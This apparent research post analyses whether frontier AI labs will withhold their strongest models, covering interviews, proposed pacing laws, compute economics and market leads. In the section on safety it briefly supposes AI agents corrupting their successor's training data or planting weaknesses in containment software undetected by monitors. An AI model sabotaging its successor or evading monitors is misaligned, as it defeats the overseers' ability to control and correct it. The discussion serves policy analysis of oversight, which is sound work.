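The scenario also includes a fictional American law, passed in 2027, that limits the gap between internal and external deployment. The scenario's writers evidently think labs would let the gap grow if nobody stopped them. This suggests they haven't changed their minds since AI 2027, but it shouldn't count as a second, independent forecast.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

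For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked people more directly involved in AI research. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits.

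The interviewers asked participants to suppose that AI systems could significantly accelerate AI research, then asked whether organisations would deploy these models or keep them internal, and what they would use them for. Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances, such as the company or what the government did.

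The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. That is hard to reconcile with the breakdown, which would give only 16 even if all six conditional answers counted as "internal", so the breakdown is safer to use.

Field and colleagues also counted how many interviews mentioned each reason:

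| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Internal | Limited compute | 10 |
| Internal | Security, or stopping abilities from spreading | 6 |
| Public | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Public | Government intervention | 7 |
| Public | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| Public | Value of specialised uses outside the lab | 4 |
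| Public | Secrets will get out anyway | 3 |

In a rough calculation supporting the compute argument, a former frontier-lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. On those numbers, a lab should use the compute itself unless customers would pay more than $1 million for it. But each extra batch of compute would be worth less to the lab, because the most useful research comes first. At some point, customers would pay more for the compute than the research would be worth.

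A startup founder thought people overrate the chance that labs will keep their strongest models secret. The founder argued that labs may dream of superintelligence, but they also have to raise another $20 billion every year, which requires showing investors growing revenue. Competition gives a lab a reason to keep its tools from others, but it also means the lab loses sales if it holds back while others are selling.

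One frontier-lab researcher expected release for two reasons. The researcher thought that if a lab tried to hide such a system, the US government would intervene and "the FBI would raid them". The researcher also saw vast incentives for labs to trade with the rest of the world, because labs know far less about every other field than they do about AI. Their lack of expertise is also a good argument against the idea that labs will run their own trading firms and drug companies.

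Some participants expected labs to keep some models internal and release others. A PhD student predicted that labs would train a large model, decline to release it because it was uneconomical and others might distil it, and then sell cheaper models distilled from it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does much the same with Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini. If this happens, someone who expects "internal" and someone who expects "public" could both claim to have been right.

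The sample is too small to show what most AI researchers think. Even if the 20 had been chosen at random, ten answers of "internal" would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 27% and 73%. The selection wasn't random, either. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations, and people who agree to an hour-long interview on this subject probably take it more seriously than those who decline. The interviewers also asked about AI 2027 before asking about deployment. Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants by position, and a single researcher devised the categories of reasons.

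The interviews are more useful as a record of the arguments. In 2025, well-informed people, including some inside the labs, disagreed about whether labs would keep their strongest models to themselves, and much of the disagreement was over money. Those who expected secrecy thought the research would be worth more than the sales, while those who expected release thought the labs couldn't do without the sales.

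### Too risky to sell, but safe enough to build its successor?

Safety is a different kind of reason to withhold a model, and Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were citing it by November 2026. Patel accepts that a model may be too dangerous to release, but he objects to the lab then using it for AI development. He compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. If the company can't trust its safeguards when a customer uses the model, he argues, it certainly shouldn't trust them when the model is building a more powerful one.

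Brinton reached the same conclusion a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public*, and proposed that labs be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research.

Patel's argument depends on the claim that the problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. For example, he says that if a lab's monitors can't spot a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they are unlikely to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the training data for the next model or leaving weaknesses in the software meant to contain it.

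That seems right about monitoring and about dangers from the model's own goals, but it is less convincing about misuse. With millions of customers, a lab has to assume that some are malicious and will keep trying until a jailbreak works. A few thousand employees, whom the lab has vetted and can watch, are a much smaller problem. A model with no aims of its own that did whatever its user asked could therefore be too dangerous to release to the public but reasonably safe to use for AI research.

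Patel's objection is strongest when a lab says it is withholding a model because it can't be sure how the model will behave. Internal use is easier to defend if the lab worries that customers would use an obedient model to build weapons. A lab that cites "safety" without saying which of these concerns it means has not yet answered the objection.

### Making labs wait

The argument soon became a dispute about legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Amodei thinks a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, but one of his principles would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to make better ones. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could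 extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic also promised to try a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic's staff have used snapshots of earlier models before training ended, so the effect of the wait depends heavily on whether it covers snapshots too.

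*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much these waits would slow things down, giving medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. For the shorter one, he also generously assumed that the rule would stay in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

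| Rule | Wait before use in AI research | Public release required first? | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own promise | 14 days | No | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days | No | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days | Yes | No estimate | No estimate |

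The delays are modest because the lab continues its research during the wait, using its previous model, which may be nearly as good. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how inadequate 14 days is. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if every wait delayed the schedule by its full length, six of them would add only 84 days.

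Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). In Lifland's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei's rule would slow the lab but wouldn't require it to release anything. It might still encourage releases, because selling a new model is one of the few valuable things the lab can do with it while the model is barred from AI research. But the lab could also leave the model unreleased, give the compute to its older models, and start using the new one in secret when the ban ends on day 91.

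Patel's amendment would close that option by barring labs from using a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. He hopes this would help researchers find alignment problems, alert governments and the public, and stop the leading company from accumulating too much power. Labs would not have to release every model, and they could take as long as they needed to build safeguards first. As an example of the rule, he says Anthropic could use Claude Mythos for its own AI research only if Claude Fable was also publicly available.

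The rule would reverse the release lag for models that do AI research, since the public would get them three months before the lab's researchers could use them for that work. A lab could still train a stronger model and keep it unreleased, as long as it didn't use that model to make a better one, so a capability gap could remain. But the gap would probably grow more slowly, because the unreleased model couldn't help build its successor.

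AdamYedidia, replying on the forum LessWrong, found most of this convincing and called the amendment a big improvement, though he would rather stop frontier progress. He was less persuaded that three months on the market without incident would show that a model can safely build its successor.

Patel's own concessions give him reason to doubt that public use would show how a model behaves when it does AI research. He accepts that the public model could have extra safeguards, and thinks it might sensibly refuse to do frontier AI research. Millions of people would then test the model on other tasks, but not on the work the lab intended it for. A model that behaved well for three months of emails and spreadsheets could still behave differently when asked to design the next model. To find out, outside researchers would need access to the internal version while it does the kind of work the lab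 uses it for.

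## Can a lab afford to give its computing power to research instead of customers?

AI research needs chips as well as models. A lab can use a chip to serve paying customers or to train new models and test ways to improve them, but not both at once. A lab that wants its best model to do research therefore has to decide how many chips to take from customers and how to pay for all its chips.

### When research is worth more than sales

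Moving a chip from customers to research pays off if

**expected future value of the research > revenue forgone**

The comparison applies to the next chip the lab might move, whose value can differ a lot from the average chip's. A lab would first move the chips that serve its least profitable users, so it would give up little profit on the first few and more on later ones. Each extra research chip is also worth less than the one before, so a lab that cared only about money would keep moving chips until the next one was worth as much for serving customers as for research.

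Better AI researchers tilt this balance towards research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, labour includes work by both people and AIs, and the progress a lab gets from one more research chip depends only on its labour per chip. If AI gives the lab ten times as much labour, an extra research chip adds about 3.5 times as much progress, because more ideas are waiting to be tested. That gain falls back to its old level only when the lab has ten times as many research chips. Tadepalli concludes that a lab whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to expand their compute in proportion.

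The lab must also be able to pay its bills. In any year,

**revenue + outside capital ≥ cost of compute + other costs**

Outside capital is money from investors and lenders, including whatever the lab has left from earlier years. Suppose the lab has N chips, each costing c a year, and each chip that serves customers brings in r a year. With other costs of O and outside capital of F, the smallest share of its chips that it can leave with customers is

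s = (cN + O − F) / (rN)

The lab can lower that share by raising more money or by earning more from each chip that serves customers. Research that will be worth a trillion dollars in 2030 is worth far more than the lost sales, but the lab still has to pay for electricity in 2027, so it needs someone to fund the research until it pays off.

### Where OpenBrain's chips go

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the AI 2027 supplement on chips, estimates how the leading lab divides its compute. Dean measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer chip counts as several. He bases the 2024 figures on OpenAI.

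| Period | Average compute, in H100-equivalents | Serving customers | Internal workloads | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| 2025 | 1 million | 30% | 28% | 40% |
| 2026 | 4 million | 28% | 30% | 40% |
| January–March 2027 | 7 million | 20% | 47% | 30% |
| April–June 2027 | 9 million | 19% | 51% | 27% |
| July–September 2027 | 12 million | 18% | 57% | 22% |
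| October–December 2027 | 15 million | 13% | 63% | 20% |

The remaining 2–4% goes to monitoring the AIs. The last row assumes the race ending, in which OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

Internal workloads include generating training data, running experiments and running the AI researchers. Experiments account for most of the growth, rising from 4% of all compute in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The AI researchers never take more than about 6%, because Dean thinks a lab with more of them would lack the compute to test their ideas. OpenBrain's customers therefore lose compute mainly to experiments, since even hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 need relatively few chips.

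The compute serving customers grows from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 2 million in late 2027, even as its share of the total falls. The amount shrinks only in the final quarter of 2027, by roughly a tenth.

Dean calls this part of the supplement a "best guess" rather than an informed forecast. He has more confidence in his financial projections, though he warns that both depend heavily on AI progressing as fast as it does in the scenario. He shrinks the customers' share in 2027 partly because he expects labs to delay releasing their best models, which are so useful for internal research. Because the table assumes this delay, it isn't independent evidence that labs will withhold models. It is more useful for checking whether OpenBrain could pay for its strategy.

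### Revenue per chip has to nearly double

Dean projects that the leading lab's revenue will grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027. He starts from OpenAI's past sales and assumes that growth will gradually slow. He also cites the research firm FutureSearch, which forecast that the leading lab would reach $100 billion by mid-2027. FutureSearch found that the fastest-growing companies had been taking less and less time to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue.

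Dividing revenue by the compute that serves customers gives a figure that Dean doesn't calculate:

| Year | Revenue | Average H100-equivalents serving customers | Revenue per H100-equivalent serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4 billion | 82,500 | $48,000 |
| 2025 | $14 billion | 300,000 | $47,000 |
| 2026 | $45 billion | 1.12 million | $40,000 |
| 2027 | $140 billion | 1.8 million | $78,000 |

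Dean makes a similar check over the whole period. He notes that compute for customers rises roughly in proportion to revenue, from 75,000 H100s in 2024 to 2 million in 2027. That is fair, since compute rises 27-fold and revenue 35-fold. But year by year, revenue per chip drifts down until 2026 and then nearly doubles, in the same year that OpenBrain stops selling its best models.

Without that jump, OpenBrain would still take in $40,000 per H100-equivalent in 2027, or about $73 billion in total. Dean estimates its compute bill that year at $100 billion, which would leave it about $27 billion short before paying employees. His separate quarterly estimates add up to $120 billion, which would make the shortfall larger. To cover the $100 billion from sales, OpenBrain would need about $55,000 per H100-equivalent.

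The formula for the smallest affordable share gives the same result. OpenBrain needs to use at least 12% of its chips to serve customers if each of those chips brings in $78,000, and at least 23% if each brings in $40,000, assuming no outside capital and no costs except compute. Dean's figures for 2027 average 17%, so OpenBrain can fund its research from sales in the first case but needs investors in the second.

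Higher revenue per chip makes OpenBrain's plan affordable, but it also increases the average revenue the lab gives up for each chip it moves from customers to research. If a chip serving customers brings in $78,000 a year, the research that replaces it has to be worth more than if the chip brought in $40,000.

### Could smaller models earn that much?

Distillation could plausibly let a lab afford to give more of its computing power to research. In AI 2027, Agent-1-mini and Agent-3-mini each cost a tenth as much as the full-size models. If OpenBrain moved all its customers from a full-size model to one of these, each chip could complete ten times as many tasks. OpenBrain could then cut the price of a task by 80% and roughly double its revenue per chip.

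But OpenBrain would need customers for about 16 times as much work in 2027 as in 2026, because each chip would do ten times as much work and 60% more chips would serve the public. Dean expects most of the demand to come from businesses that want a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can take over an employee's job. Businesses might buy a lot of this work if they compare its price with a salary.

Agent-3-mini doesn't go on sale until July 2027, so OpenBrain has to rely on Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini for revenue in the first half of the year. If revenue grows at a steady rate through 2027, OpenBrain has to earn about $65,000 per H100-equivalent, at an annual rate, in those six months, which is 60% more than in 2026. By the last quarter, it has to earn about $105,000.

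Dean mentions another way to earn more from fewer chips. Before general release, labs might sell sensitive abilities, such as AI agents that defend against hackers, to companies and institutions at high prices. These sales would help pay for research, and the public would wait longer for access.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a jump as large as OpenBrain's near-doubling is possible. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier. The cost of serving customers rose only 135%, to $2.4 billion. Anthropic therefore took in about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, about six times the $1.14 it took in per dollar in the first half of 2025.

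But Anthropic managed this while launching new models, whereas OpenBrain would have to do it after withdrawing its best models from sale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A lab selling only smaller models might have to cut prices more deeply, depending on what its rivals offer.

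### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

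For Anthropic, the best evidence is its spending. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and about $2.7 billion on compute for customers, according to figures from *The Information* that Epoch AI collected. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026 from the company's stock-market filing. Kahn's $2.4 billion for serving customers is 27% of that $8.945 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also puts the customers' share at less than a third.

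| Lab and period | Share serving customers | Dean's figure for the same year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | 30% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | 30% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About 27% | 28% |

In 2025 both labs gave customers a larger share of their compute than Dean expected. By 2026 Anthropic's split almost exactly matched his guess, and its filing fits the leaked estimate, quoted by Patel, that more than 70% of its compute goes to training, experiments and internal use. OpenAI shifted its compute towards customers between 2024 and 2025, so not all labs shift towards research as their models improve.

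Anthropic also made its shift toward research without cutting customers off. It more than doubled its spending on serving them and increased research spending even faster. It could afford both because each dollar spent on serving customers brought in much more revenue than before. The 2027 figures in Dean's tables depend on the same pattern.

Like the leaked estimate, these shares don't show which model a lab sells. A lab could use half its chips to serve customers and still offer them only old models.

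OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to an account of its leaked financial statements in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If its compute grew steadily that year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, half of them serving customers, so each of those brought in roughly $29,000. Dean's figure for 2025 was $47,000, even though his revenue forecast of $14 billion was close.

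Anthropic seems to have done much better in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that both companies' compute will grow about fourfold this year, which would mean doubling in six months. If Anthropic's compute doubled in the first half, and if 27% of spending corresponds to 27% of chips, the company earned about $70,000 a year for each H100-equivalent serving customers in that period. Uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips alone gives a range of about $50,000 to $100,000. Even the low end is above Dean's $40,000 for 2026, and the $70,000 estimate is close to what OpenBrain needs in 2027.

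Anthropic may also be using more of its compute to automate research than Dean expected. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. During one week in July, AI-driven research took about 12% of the company's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That would be up to 9% of all its compute, compared with the 4% Dean expected for 2026. The categories may not match, since AI-driven research could include experiments that Dean counts separately.

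### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and a week later it added results for July to September. Rijo (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the quarter in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, bringing the total for the first nine months to $33.2 billion. Dean forecast that the leading lab's revenue would be $45 billion in 2026. Anthropic will pass that unless its revenue falls by almost a third in the last quarter.

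Despite those sales, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute booked years ahead, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit.

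The expensive compute matters more here. Anthropic could have avoided buying some of it by moving chips between research and customers. It paid the premium instead, so it presumably thought the extra chips were worth at least that much. A lab that runs short of chips can try to outbid other buyers before it has to choose between researchers and customers.

Long-term contracts are cheaper, but they commit a lab for years. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo describes these as stretching over two decades, which would average about $45 billion a year, though the payments may be uneven. Kahn points out that Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much customers use Claude, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion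 of contracted sales still to deliver. It tells investors it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

Under these commitments, a lab pays for a chip however it is used, so moving the chip from customers to research saves nothing and loses all the revenue it would have earned. If demand for Claude fell, though, some chips would not be needed for customers, and research would be the obvious use for them. Anthropic would then be doing more research because sales were weak, which is when it could least afford to.

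### Selling now to do more research later

Sales also pay for research, which is the best argument for expecting labs to keep serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for an H100-equivalent in 2024, or about $17,000 a year. Rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026, which would bring that to roughly $22,000. If a chip serving customers earns $70,000 a year, $48,000 is left after rent, enough to rent two more chips for a year. Using the chip for research today therefore means giving up about two chips' worth of research next year.

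That estimate overstates the return from sales because it leaves out salaries and cloud companies' share of revenue, and because an additional chip would earn less than the average one. But it fits Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the company used its new income and funding to sign up for more compute. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre.

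The argument depends on labs being able to buy more chips, which they can for now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could expand by outbidding other users, but this may not last. If the two had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Extra revenue would then buy fewer extra chips, and a lab that wanted to do more research would have to take more of the compute for it from its own customers.

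It also assumes that research can wait a year. A lab that expected to automate most of its research within months would not want to wait, even for three times the chips, because a competitor could get there first. A lab moving as fast as OpenBrain does in the summer of 2027 would sell only as much as it needed to pay its bills.

Investors might cover part of those bills. OpenAI's sales covered less than 40% of its 2025 costs, which Cape Fear Advisors puts at $34 billion. It has still committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. After a close reading of Anthropic's filing for prospective shareholders, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

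Shareholders who disliked the plan would have trouble stopping it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust will choose a majority of the board. Investors could still refuse to put in more money, and revenue is a large part of what persuades them to invest. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared less well with its competitors'. A lab that withheld its best model would probably see a similar slowdown and have to convince investors that it was deliberate.

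The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses revenue as one of three measures to predict when AI will automate coding. If labs began keeping their best models to themselves, their revenue would depend on the weaker models they still sold, and the method would underestimate AI progress.

How long a lab could go without revenue from customers depends on its savings. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and its operating expenses that quarter were about $15.5 billion, excluding the donation charge. With no revenue, it could keep spending at that rate for a little over two years. If its spending doubled every year, the money would last less than a year and a half, and building its own data centres would use it up sooner. OpenBrain goes only six months in 2027 without a major release, and it has products to sell throughout. A lab in Anthropic's position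 could afford those six months even if revenue per chip never rose, but it couldn't fund two decades of compute commitments from savings.

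## Can a lab hold its market with smaller or older models?

OpenBrain can go six months without a major release only if its customers stay, and they will stay only while nobody else sells them something better. A lab therefore loses few sales by withholding a model as long as its older or smaller products still beat the competition. How long that lasts depends mostly on the lab's lead, the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival.

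### How a lead limits the wait

Suppose a lab starts using a new model internally in January, and its nearest rival builds an equally good one in July and sells it immediately. The lab can withhold its model for at most about six months, the length of its lead, without losing sales, because customers can then buy an equally good model from the rival.

The limit is usually tighter, because the lab is selling something older in the meantime and rivals will overtake that first. Let A be the age of the model on sale, counted from the day the lab began using it. Let ℓ be the lead and r the time rivals wait before releasing their own models. If prices are similar, the lab has the best product on the market while

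**A < ℓ + r**

If a lab is six months ahead of rivals that release their models immediately, and it starts selling each model three months after first using it, it has to release the next one within another three months to stay ahead in the market.

In *AI 2027*, competitors are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Their products approach Agent-2, OpenBrain's January model, in July, which makes the lead about six months. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, distilled from Agent-3, which it built in March. Competitors six months behind would match Agent-3 in September, so a distilled version that kept nearly all of its ability could be the best product on sale for up to two months.

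In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the story with actual events and found the race closer than it had predicted, with the top American companies zero to two months apart. The table below keeps OpenBrain's dates from the story and shifts the competitors' releases to fit different leads.

| OpenBrain's lead | Rivals sell Agent-2's equal | Rivals sell Agent-3's equal | Agent-3-mini at its launch in July |
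|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | January | March | 4 months too late |
| 2 months | March | May | 2 months too late |
| 3 months | April | June | 1 month too late |
| 6 months | July | September | Best on sale for up to 2 months |
| 9 months | October | December | Best on sale for up to 5 months |

The plan needs a lead of more than four months, because OpenBrain launches Agent-3-mini four months after it builds Agent-3. A three-month lead, the bottom of AI 2027's range, would be too short. A lab under more pressure could probably distil its model sooner. But with a two-month lead, it would have to sell something as good as Agent-2 by March and something close to Agent-3 by May.

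A lab with a short lead can't wait long to release a model, but the capability gap can still be wide. At OpenBrain's pace in spring 2027, about two and a half times normal, a two-month lead leaves the best public model five months of normal progress behind. At September's pace, the same lead would equal more than four years of normal progress.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's grades objected that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because each was ahead in different areas. If so, a lab could withhold only the abilities in which it was ahead.

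In the latest comparison, OpenAI's public models were about three months behind Anthropic's in coding. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 67 on an index of coding ability, about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had come out 86 days earlier, according to the dates in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). When Astra came out, Anthropic was already selling Fable 5.1, which scored 70. Either company may have had its model in-house long before releasing it.

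### What customers do when a rival releases

Customers can switch quickly. About two weeks after its release, Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending that the expense platform Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to different companies' models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

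Astra won this business without being the strongest model. It scored five points below Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' broader index, but on coding it matched Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. The formula therefore understates the risk to a lab that withholds its best model, because a rival can also take customers with a model that is slightly worse and much cheaper.

The Ramp figures compare Astra with only one of Anthropic's models, so they don't show that OpenAI overtook Anthropic as a whole. Many businesses had already chosen the cheaper Opus 5 over Fable 5, according to the Chinese news report *从“减速”到“加油* (潘, 2026). Opus 5 scored about the same as Fable 5 on the coding index, so customers who bought it for programming gave up little. Their choice is decent evidence for OpenBrain's strategy, since it suggests that businesses will take the smaller model if it does their work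 about as well.

Some investors also told Reuters that Astra was no great threat to Anthropic, because large companies are slow to change suppliers. Such customers might stay with a lab for a few months after a rival overtakes it. But large customers can also switch to their own models. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, is looking to use Claude less as it develops more AI itself.

Investors expected the lead to change hands repeatedly as each company released a new generation of models. A lab that is only sometimes ahead can't plan on withholding a model for long, because it may not know whether it is still ahead until a rival's next release.

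### If the leading labs held back together

If every lab with an equally good model also withheld it, r would have no limit and the lead would stop mattering. Mills reported that people at both OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. Labs with the same safety worries could reach the same decision separately, without a formal agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist has also proposed industry-wide limits, though on developing AI rather than selling it.

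Each lab would still be tempted to release its new model before the others. Imagine three labs that each earn $30 billion a year from older models while equally strong new ones sit unreleased. If one lab released its new model and took half of the others' sales, it would earn $60 billion and they would earn $15 billion each. But the others could respond quickly because they would have finished models too. The first lab would keep its advantage only until they added safeguards and prepared a product, which makes restraint among three well-matched labs less fragile than the potential gain in sales suggests.

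On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Astra was already on sale and taking customers, and within a week Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter it. This was a mild test, since nobody had promised to withhold anything, but agreeing in public that the race was too fast did not remove the pressure to respond to a rival's product.

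The more labs there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back their strongest models. If each lab independently had a 90% chance of holding back, all of them would do so 73% of the time in a group of three, but only 12% of the time in a group of twenty. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading frontier labs in the United States and dozens of strong labs in China.

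However, the Chinese labs can only sell what they have built, so if the American labs held together, their hold on the market would depend on their lead over the best lab outside the group. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka calculates that it matched Fable 5.1's score 64 days after Anthropic put that model on sale. So if the American labs had agreed at the start of September to sell nothing newer than Fable 5.1, anyone could have downloaded a model as good as their best product about two months later.

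That lag is measured against public models. If the American labs had been using Fable 5.1 or an equivalent model for two months before selling it, Moonshot was about four months behind what they had in-house. On these figures, labs that jointly withheld their models could lengthen the wait by a few months, but not by years.

Moonshot's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, only because the company had released nothing better since. Even so, the lag may be unusually short by past standards. Epoch AI, using a different index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months as America tightens its chip controls and cracks down on distillation. The American labs could then all withhold their stronger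 models for most of a year before a Chinese product overtook their public ones.

Open-weight models can hurt a lab well before they match its best product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A customer who needs only those tasks has little reason to pay extra for a stronger model. A lab that sold only older models would be especially exposed, because it would be withholding the abilities that customers couldn't download for free.

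### How good does the smaller model have to be?

How far a distilled model lags behind the original can be measured in months. Suppose Agent-3-mini is only as good as a model OpenBrain could have built in February, a month before Agent-3. Competitors six months behind would match it in August, a month after its launch. If OpenBrain's lead were only two months, it would have one month after first using Agent-3 to distil it, launch the small version and sell it before a rival caught up.

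Low prices can help a lab hold its market for longer. If Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much to run as a rival's full-size model of equal ability, most customers will stay with Agent-3-mini. But the rival can distil its own model too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this kind of distillation as routine at frontier labs. A cheap model therefore gives the leader a lasting advantage only if the large model it was distilled from is better than the rival's.

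A lab that hides its large model's reasoning can train a better small model than outsiders who distil the large one without permission. The lab can train on everything the large model writes while working through a problem, whereas outsiders may see only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic measured the difference using Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

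Mills writes that some people see another possibility, in which labs keep their frontier models internal and sell products for business, science and mathematics that run on them. For example, a lab might sell a pharmaceutical company the results of an analysis without letting it query the model directly. The lab would still earn some revenue from the model, and anyone trying to copy the model would have much less to work with. The capability gap would also be harder to define, since customers would benefit from a model they couldn't use directly.

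### Can faster research stretch the lead?

A lab can use a withheld model to speed up its research, but a faster pace alone doesn't lengthen its lead in time or let it withhold the next model for longer. Suppose two labs are two months apart and the leader's new model triples its pace of progress. Over the next two months the leader makes six months of normal progress and its rival makes two, so the gap between them grows from two months of normal progress to six. The rival then builds a similar model, triples its own pace and can cover those six months of progress in two, so the leader is still two months ahead despite the wider gap in ability.

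The lead grows if the rival gets less of a speed-up, perhaps because it has fewer chips for experiments. If the rival's pace only doubles, then after another year it is behind by 18 months of normal progress. It needs nine more months to reach the level the leader had at that point, and the leader could withhold a model for most of that time.

DeepCent, the Chinese company in AI 2027, is in this position. It progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. By August its research multiplier is 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain.

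Withholding a model can add to a lab's lead only while rivals have nothing similar, so the lab needs a substantial lead before secrecy can extend it.

### When secrets leak

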